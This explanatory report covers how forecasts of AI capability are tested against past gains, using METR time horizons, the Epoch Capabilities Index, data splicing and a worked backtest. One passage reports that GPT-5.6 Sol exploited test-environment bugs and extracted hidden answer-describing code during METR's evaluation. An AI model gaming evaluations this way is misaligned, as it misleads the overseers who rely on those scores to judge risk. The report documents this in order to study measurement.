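# Testing forecasts of AI capability against past capability gains

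## What it means to test a capability forecast against the past

A forecast of AI capability estimates when AI systems will be able to do a specified task, such as writing software without human programmers. Governments and AI developers want these forecasts because safeguards take time to prepare. Most of the forecasts rely on a capability-growth model, a rule that maps time, computing power or research effort to a measured level of ability. One way to check such a model is retrodiction, in which the analyst withholds part of the historical record from the model and compares its estimates for that part with what happened.

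Analysts test capability forecasts against the past because the events they most want to date haven't happened yet. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to date the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Nobody can score that date yet, but analysts can score how well the model behind such a date predicts gains that AI systems have already made. They can check whether the model, given the data of 2023, would have put the systems of 2025 in roughly the right place. They can also check whether it would have predicted the correct milestone intervals, meaning the time between the dates on which leading systems reached two stated levels.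 This is an imperfect substitute for scoring the forecast itself, since a model that is right about 2025 can still be wrong about 2028.

Even the substitute requires a measure of ability that covers many years. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) cover too short a period, because early systems score near zero and the leading systems score near the maximum a few years or even months later. Most published tests use one of two measures that avoid this problem.

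### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the one shell script out of four file names. One of the longest, speeding up a financial program by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes eight hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks in more than 800 timed runs, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, except for 21 tasks whose times the researchers estimated.

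AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o1, h was about 39 minutes. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, so h is the 50% horizon. The same curve yields an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes should succeed on about a fifth of tasks that take people 500 minutes, because the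 curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR (2026) puts the historical measurement error at about a factor of two in each direction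 and regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and found something close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means the horizon always takes the same time to double. They estimated this doubling time at 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the milestone interval between a one-hour and an eight-hour horizon, which is three doublings, should be 621 days, or about 20 months, a claim that past data can contradict.

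Long-range forecasts depend far more on the rate of improvement than on the starting level of capability. In one example, Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and reached a one-month horizon (167 working hours) after 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

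### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per system, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which links benchmarks through the systems they have in common. Suppose an old system and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have both taken a hard test. The middling system's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which puts the old and new systems on one scale even though they share no test.

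Epoch AI does this for all systems and benchmarks at once, with a formula of the same logistic shape as METR's:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If two benchmarks are equally difficult but have different values of α, scores rise faster on the one with the higher α. As a system moves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together and reports a range of plausible values for each system.

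The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary zero point and unit size, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between systems' scores are meaningful, so analysts state the index's growth in points per year rather than in doublings. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

Neither measure uses release dates or training compute to produce its scores. If a time trend were built into the scores, any test of that trend would be circular. The ECI assumes that one number can describe a system, which is not exactly true. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability implied, and worse on one that uses images. Still, the two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the time horizon rose in a straight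 line with estimated ability, and the line accounted for 85% of the variation, so steady gains in the ECI correspond roughly to steady doublings of the time horizon.

With either measure, analysts usually keep only the frontier systems, meaning those that set a new record on release. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fits its trends to these systems only, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes the same rule as one of its ways of preparing the data. Analysts do this because forecasts usually concern the best available system, and including small, cheap models released later would lower the trend. The rule leaves few data points. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier systems for six years of progress.

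### Three families of model

The simplest capability-growth model is a curve in calendar time. The analyst plots ability against release date, fits a curve to the points and extends it. METR's exponential is one such curve, and Epoch AI has tried eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Here the date stands in for everything that drives progress, including larger training runs and better algorithms, so the forecast holds only while their combined effect follows the curve. But such a curve has only a few adjustable numbers, so even a short record can provide evidence against it.

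Two-step models first forecast a general ability score, then use it to forecast a benchmark result. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a straight line to predict the score from release date and an S-shaped curve to predict the result on a particular benchmark from the score. Their scores included the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two systems and pick the one they prefer, and the first principal component of benchmark results, the single weighted sum that captures most of the variation among systems. Researchers can fit the S-curve to every system with a score, not just record-setting ones, and Elo ratings do not hit a ceiling as benchmark scores do. Because either step can introduce errors, Pimpale and colleagues tested the second step alone before testing the two together.

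More ambitious models start from causes, and one line of them uses the human brain as a yardstick. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg with pioneering this approach; they based their dates on how many operations per second a brain performs. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, and then when developers would have that much. She measured this in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE added a feedback loop, in which AI takes over research tasks and so speeds up its own improvement. The AI Futures Project kept this loop but stopped using the brain as a yardstick. It extends METR's time-horizon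 trend to the length it guesses an Automated Coder would need, uses this to set the effective compute required, and simulates how computing power, human labour and automated research raise effective compute to that level.

A causal model can represent things that a calendar curve cannot, such as a shortage of chips, but it is much harder to check. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The feedback loop, in which automated research speeds up AI progress, is also hard to test because any effect it had up to 2025 was small enough that people still argue about its size. A model could therefore reproduce those years well while getting the feedback loop badly wrong, even though its forecast depends heavily on that loop.

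### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

Other fields check their models in the same way. In the economics of technology, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond fitted trends to past stretches of cost data, scored them on the years that followed, and derived a formula for how large the errors should be. Climate scientists run their models over past decades and compare the output with recorded temperatures. Some of these tests provide much stronger evidence than others, though people often describe them all as "checking the model against history".

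The weakest test of a forecast is how closely its curve fits the data used to set the curve's parameters, since the analyst chose those parameters to make the fit close. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and reports this kind of fit. The paper says in a footnote that the fit is "in-sample" because the dataset is small, and that the aim was to locate the bend in the curve rather than to forecast accurately. The exponential that Kwa and colleagues use also fits its own data closely, accounting for at least 96% of the variation. They chose not to try more flexible curves for the forecast because, with 12 points, the extra parameters would probably improve the fit but make the forecast worse. They also note that the early part of an S-curve looks very like an exponential. A close fit to that part is therefore poor evidence for either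 curve.

A backcast, in which the analyst runs the model backwards from its starting date to see what earlier values it implies, is harder to pass. Kwa and colleagues did something close to this. Their systems from 2023 to 2025 gave a doubling time of 172 days. To extend the series back, they wrote 66 very short tasks that even systems as weak as GPT-2 could score above zero on, and they finished writing the tasks before running any AI system on them. The series from 2019 onwards gave a doubling time of 207 days, and the difference is within the margin of error. Over four years, the two rates lead to values that differ by a factor of about 2.7, which is modest compared with the total rise from two seconds to 110 minutes.

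This is real evidence, because nobody had measured the older systems on this scale when the first slope was published. But it is weaker than it looks, because the 207-day figure also includes the recent systems, so the two estimates share data. A backcast is also easier than a forecast, because analysts already know roughly what past systems could do. No analyst in 2025 would have published a model implying that GPT-2 could do an hour's programming. The main risk to a forecast is that the pace of progress changes after the last data point, and a backcast doesn't test for this because it is made after the changes have happened.

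To backtest a forecasting model, an analyst chooses a cutoff date, fits the model to the data from before it, and scores its predictions against the data from after it. For example, Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through leading capability scores up to September 2024, and the following year's systems scored slightly above that line.

An analyst testing a forecast against the past already knows the outcome. Pimpale and colleagues kept later data out of the fit by recalculating their principal component at each cutoff from the results available by then, but it is harder to keep later knowledge out of the analyst's choices. Ho and colleagues say they chose a September 2024 cutoff because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were about to appear. That made the test harder, but another analyst could as easily choose a cutoff that makes it easier.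 Hindsight can also influence the form of the model. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, the best predictor on three of the four measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Someone fitting curves in early 2024 would have had no reason to separate the two groups. When an analyst compares eight curves, the top one also owes its rank partly to luck. Epoch AI guarded against some of this by choosing its main measure, the error over the next six months, in advance.

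Testers can partly remove hindsight when the forecaster is an AI system. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) poses questions as of past dates and restricts the system's research to material published by then. New questions can be dated after the system's training data ends. Human analysts can't be tested this way because they remember what happened.

Only a forecast made in advance prevents the forecaster from choosing a model after seeing the results. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026 systems with simple tooling would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the best-equipped systems would score 87%. Once those figures were public, no later choice of curve or cutoff could improve them. By early March 2026, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) judged that their mid-January prediction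 of the 50% time horizon for that year was clearly too conservative. A backtest run in March would have been unlikely to contain that mistake, because its author would have seen the new measurements before choosing the forecasting model. But forecasts made in advance take longer to test. Pimpale and colleagues had to wait eleven months to check theirs, whereas the 38 systems in their backtest already had scores when they began.

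## Building the historical record: milestones, dates and changing measurements

A backtest needs a list of AI systems, each with a date and a score, and analysts have to compile that list themselves. They choose the milestone levels, decide which systems to count and which event sets each system's date, and look for the scores that existed at the cutoff. A poor choice at any of these steps can change a milestone interval by weeks or months.

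METR's time horizons show how this happens. The figures below are 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. METR (2026) published them in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, when it replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228.

| System | Released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
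| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

All of these figures predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

### Levels, dates and systems

The time leading systems took to go from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour horizon depends on which task suite is used. On the original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls four minutes short of an hour, so o3 is the first to reach one hour, in April 2025, and GPT-5 reaches two hours 113 days later. On the revised suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches one hour in February and o3 passes two hours by one minute, so the interval is 51 days. The revisions to the estimates are well within the margin of error, and lowering o3's revised estimate by 1% would put it back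 under two hours.

Using levels further apart reduces the problem. An error of a factor of two at one end of an interval amounts to one doubling, which is the whole distance from one hour to two but only about a sixth of the distance from four minutes to four hours. An analyst can also read the crossing dates off a line fitted to all the systems, so that no single score determines them, but this assumes the shape of growth that the backtest is supposed to check.

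Most analysts date a system by its public release. If the delay between finishing a system and releasing it were constant, every date would be late by the same amount and the intervals between systems would still be right. But if the delay grew from two months to six between one system and the next, the measured interval would be four months too long, and progress would look slower than it was.

Including unreleased systems can considerably change the measured pace of progress. In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public systems could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and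 otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal systems rule out this interpretation. However, developers rarely publish completion dates. An analyst who uses completion dates for recent systems and release dates for older ones will make the latest interval too short, which also looks like acceleration.

Evaluation dates are worse, because they depend on the evaluator's workload. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a system and sometimes takes much longer to publish. According to its log, it added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its public tracker on 4 April 2025, more than five weeks after release, and o3 on 16 April, the day of release. Using these dates instead of release dates shortens the interval between the two models from 51 days to 12.

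The next choice is whether to count only record-setting systems. METR warns that its tracker does not include all of the most capable systems, and in early September 2026 it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If nobody measures the first system to reach a level, the milestone gets the date of the next tested system that reaches it. That lengthens the recorded interval before the milestone and shortens the one after it.

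Luck also affects which systems set records. If ten systems are equally able, the one with the most favourable measurement error takes the record, and testing more systems makes a large favourable error more likely. METR has tested many more systems from 2025 than from the years before 2023, so this effect probably makes recent growth look slightly faster than it was. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), written by a main contributor to its original paper, says that it makes little sense to care whether a system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

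Counting every named release includes some versions that are barely better than their predecessors. On the original suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, 57% above the March version. On the revised suite, the November version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes and the March version 3.5 minutes.

A backtest should use the scores that existed at the cutoff. For a cutoff of September 2025, the figures available at the time showed a 26-fold rise in the horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but METR's revised figures show a 61-fold rise. A model fitted to the revised figures therefore starts with a steeper trend than anyone could have seen at the cutoff and predicts shorter intervals for 2026. METR publishes both datasets, so an analyst can fit and score a model on the original suite alone, but only for systems released up to November 2025.

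The Epoch Capabilities Index has a milder form of the same problem, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and new results can change old scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 167. At a rate of 14 points a year, that one-point difference equals about 26 days of progress.

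### Joining two versions of a test

In January 2026, METR changed the tasks it uses to measure the time horizon but kept the definition. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly to clarify instructions, update time estimates or close loopholes. It also switched to different testing software, which had a small effect. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Time horizon estimates fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

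Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used seven systems with scores on both suites to work out how one suite converts to the other. The fitted line was:

log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

The constant a multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it has no effect on growth rates, but the slope does. If the slope were 1, a doubling on the old suite would also be a doubling on the new one. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling on the old suite becomes about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and a tenfold rise becomes a sixteenfold rise.

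Splicing the two series can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose horizons double every 165 days on the old suite and the pace never changes. An analyst who plots old-suite scores for the early systems and new-suite scores for the later ones will see the doubling time fall to about 137 days (165 ÷ 1.206) at the join. The drop comes entirely from the change of tasks. Shifting the later points up or down until the two series meet doesn't remove the bend. The analyst has to multiply the logarithms of the old scores by 1.206 as well, or use one suite throughout.

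To build its long series, METR joined the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to later systems' scores on the new suite, because running the three older models on that suite would have needed significant changes to the agent software. The doubling time from 2019 onwards did not change, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well, as one would expect if joining the two sets of scores had added a small bend.

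The 95% confidence interval for Costa's slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the 165 days in the example could become anything from 162 to 119. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems tested on both suites. The slope can't show which suite is closer to the true pace. METR considers the new suite better overall, and if that is right, the old record understated growth.

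### A thin record from one main source

Costa calculated this slope as part of a wider audit. Costa originally planned to forecast capability milestones from public records up to 12 August 2026, but concluded that the records could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The audit is not a full census. It covers 62 systems chosen for importance and available data. Of these, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both.

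All 35 open-weight systems in this record have a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Only seven systems, none from 2026, have both measurements and can be used to fit and test a model that predicts time horizon from training compute. A trend fitted to release dates can use all 26 horizons, because release dates are public.

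Costa also found that 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative events, such as benchmark results and field experiments, came from METR's time-horizon programme. These measurements are useful, but they share tasks, scoring rules and fitting methods, so one mistake can affect them all.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind, which METR corrected in March 2026. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep success curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong systems succeed at most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and their horizons came out too long. The penalty tended to make the horizons of weak systems too short. Together, these errors exaggerated growth, so a backtest on the uncorrected figures would have found intervals between milestones that were too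 short.

### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The result was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, meaning that tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

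METR's suite consists of 79 families of similar tasks. To test whether the curve could predict results it had not been fitted to, Nguyen and Fithian divided these families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their estimates did better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates.

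GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes lies in the flat stretch, so it is a poor starting point for a milestone interval. A small gain in ability there can move the horizon from 4 minutes to 15, which would make a model that predicts steady doublings seem wrong. Measuring the interval between levels on either side of the stretch, such as one minute and one hour, avoids this problem.

The findings do little to weaken the evidence for the long-run trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty well across the whole suite, and they do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where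 its labels in minutes are misleading. This may not hold for longer tasks, because difficulty might not keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range.

### The top of the scale

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data for fitting the success curve of a system that can do most of them. METR's warning about values above 16 hours came in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. The record should list a system at this ceiling as "at least 16 hours", because listing it as exactly 16 would make progress appear to stop, and leaving it out would omit a real gain.

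Estimates become sensitive to the choice of tasks well below the measurement ceiling. METR's standard method gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a corrected time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Excluding tasks with public descriptions lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those few tasks.

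In another check, METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change can only raise the system's success rate. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, it could be steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect. Most of the alternative analyses it tried lowered recent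 horizons, though generally within the wide confidence intervals. The standard record may therefore date the latest milestones somewhat too early.

How evaluators score cheating can affect the result more than any of these choices. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the system exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scores slightly below Opus 4.6 if the attempts count as failures, but more than four doublings above it if they count as successes.

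METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for judging risk, but an analyst can't then use the conclusion as evidence for the trend, because it is partly based on the trend.

Faulty test questions can also limit the highest score a system can reach. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks for which Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores, has 500 problems. OpenAI audited 138 that AI systems often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that failed these and solved all the others would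 score about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted 87% for the best-equipped systems in January 2026.

OpenAI also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them produce the specific answer a faulty test accepts. Faulty tests make systems reach a high-score milestone too late, while leaked problems make them reach it too early, and nobody can separate the two effects from the scores alone. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

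### Clean tasks and real work

Critics also argue that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no system in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR counts a task as messier if it has more features of real work, such as changing circumstances and mistakes that can't be undone. Witkin also thinks METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans are too high. METR recruited people largely through its staff's professional contacts, got about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On a sample of 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

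If every estimate of how long humans take were too high by the same factor, the intervals between milestones would not change. Witkin's more serious claim is that the error grows with task length, because an expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but might finish a five-hour task in one hour. In that case, the range from one minute to five hours would span 5.9 doublings instead of 8.2, and the doubling time over that range would be about 40% longer.

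METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It says on its tracker that the tasks are "cleaner" than real economic work and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* also agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed. But it argues that this hardly affects the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. An error that grew to a factor of five across that whole range would lengthen the doubling time by about 20%, half as much as in Witkin's case. The article says the recent trend is less certain, because most of the long tasks have no human timings, and that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

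Data from real work now provide a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often agents complete research tasks inside the company. In October 2026 they succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed a four-hour horizon on METR's suite nearly a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

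These results show that milestones arrive later in real work, but they are weaker evidence on whether the intervals between milestones are also longer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. OpenAI's published success rates suggest faster growth at lower reliability. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. However, the mix of tasks that researchers give to agents may have changed, and seven months is too short a record for a backtest.

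METR has begun to measure messier work itself. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks to test capability, including one built on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November 2026 it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useful. The longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale but change the suite again, so joining the new scores to the old ones will require systems tested on both.

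## Running a backtest, and how accurate published ones have been

A backtest repeats the same forecasting exercise from several dates in the past. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date and set aside every score from after it.
2. Fit the model to the scores that remain.
3. Predict all the later scores, including those furthest from the cutoff.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual scores, and note how far ahead each one reached.
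5. Move the cutoff forward and start again.

The third step requires all the later scores because the next system's score is usually the easiest to predict. Small errors in forecasts two months ahead are weak evidence that a forecast made in 2026 about 2028 will also have a small error.

The last step, repeating the test from different cutoffs, matters because a single cutoff can be lucky or unlucky. A forecast that starts just before a burst of progress will look too slow, while one made by the same method just after it may look fine. Forecasters in other fields call this rolling-origin testing. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, it changed which model came out best.

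At each new cutoff, the analyst can keep all the older data or drop the oldest. Dropping the oldest lets the model adapt sooner when the pace changes, but with only a dozen or so record-setting systems, few analysts have data to spare. If they keep everything, successive fits share most of their data, so five cutoffs provide much less evidence than five independent tests would.

### Choosing an error measure and a rival

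For a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, analysts often use the root-mean-square error. They square each miss, average the squares and take the square root, so large misses count for more than small ones. This measure has an advantage over R², the share of variation a model accounts for, because R² also depends on how widely the test scores vary, and that spread is hard to estimate from a few systems.

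Percentage points become misleading near the top of a scale. Improving from 50% to 60% raises a system's odds of success by half, from 1 to 1.5, while improving from 90% to 95% more than doubles them, from 9 to 19. A five-point forecast error near the top can therefore represent more progress than a ten-point error in the middle.

Time horizons have no ceiling, but they range from seconds to many hours, so an average error in minutes would depend almost entirely on the latest systems. Analysts therefore take logarithms and count the error in doublings. Predicting 2 minutes for a system that reaches 4 is then an error of one doubling, the same as predicting 100 minutes for a system that reaches 200. Counting in doublings also suits METR's measurement error, which is about a factor of two in each direction whatever the length of the task.

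People who plan safeguards usually care about dates, so a third option is to measure the error in the date of crossing a level. For a steady exponential, the error in days is the error in doublings multiplied by the doubling time in days. However, some milestones haven't been reached yet. If the forecast date was January and no system has crossed the level by October, the error is at least nine months, but its final size is unknown. An analyst who scores only the milestones already reached leaves out the forecasts that were much too early, which makes the model's record look better than it is.

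The choice of measure can also favour one model over another. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares its own curves with METR's by mean squared error, but warns that the comparison isn't fair because the researchers fitted the two kinds of model to minimise different quantities.

Whatever the measure, an error needs something to compare it with. One common comparison is:

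skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ rival's error)

A skill above zero means the model did better than the baseline. The air-pollution study uses persistence, the forecast that nothing will change, as its baseline and finds the longest lead time at which each model still has positive skill. This is useful to anyone relying on a forecast, because a model that predicts tomorrow well may be no use for next week.

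Persistence, which forecasts no change, is too easy to beat as a baseline for AI capability because leading scores have risen so steadily. A better baseline is a straight line fitted to past results, using a logarithmic scale for time horizons. If a model with feedback loops and twenty parameters can't forecast the following year more accurately than that line, its record is no reason to trust the added complexity.

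### A worked example

METR's revised figures allow a small backtest by hand. The 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 713 days later. That is an increase of about 17 times, or 4.1 doublings, so the horizon doubled roughly every 174 days.

Suppose the analyst sets the cutoff at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asks when a system will reach 320 minutes. That is 5.3 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, or 2.4 doublings, so the trend predicts a wait of about 420 days. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes after 273 days, 147 days earlier than predicted. The trend's prediction for the day Opus 4.5 came out was 178 minutes, which was too low by 142 minutes, or 0.85 of a doubling.

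But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The trend reaches 170 minutes after about 261 days and 729 minutes after about 627 days. The actual wait of 273 days falls near the early end of that range, so measurement error alone could explain the miss, but only barely.

An error in the last score before the cutoff matters even more, because it changes both the slope of the trend and the point from which the forecast starts. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon were 32 minutes, the doubling time would be 223 days and the predicted wait 742 days; if it were 106 minutes, they would be 145 and 231 days. The real uncertainty is probably smaller than this range suggests, because all the systems attempted the same tasks, and an unusual set of tasks would tend to shift their horizons in the same direction.

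METR's later correction may also explain some of the miss. If it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the predicted wait would fall to 364 days and the miss to 91 days.

The procedure also requires predictions for the systems in between. The trend gives 73 minutes for o3 and 115 for GPT-5, but their measured horizons were 121 and 214. o3 was 0.72 doublings above the trend, GPT-5 0.89 and Opus 4.5 0.85, so nearly all of the gap opened within 51 days of the cutoff and it grew little afterwards. If the trend's growth rate had been too slow, the gap would have kept widening. This pattern looks more like a single jump around o3, or a measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was too low.

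The root-mean-square of these errors is 0.82 doublings. A persistence forecast, which would have left the horizon at 60 minutes, has an error of 1.85 doublings. The trend's skill against persistence is therefore about 0.56, which seems respectable given that every one of its forecasts was too low.

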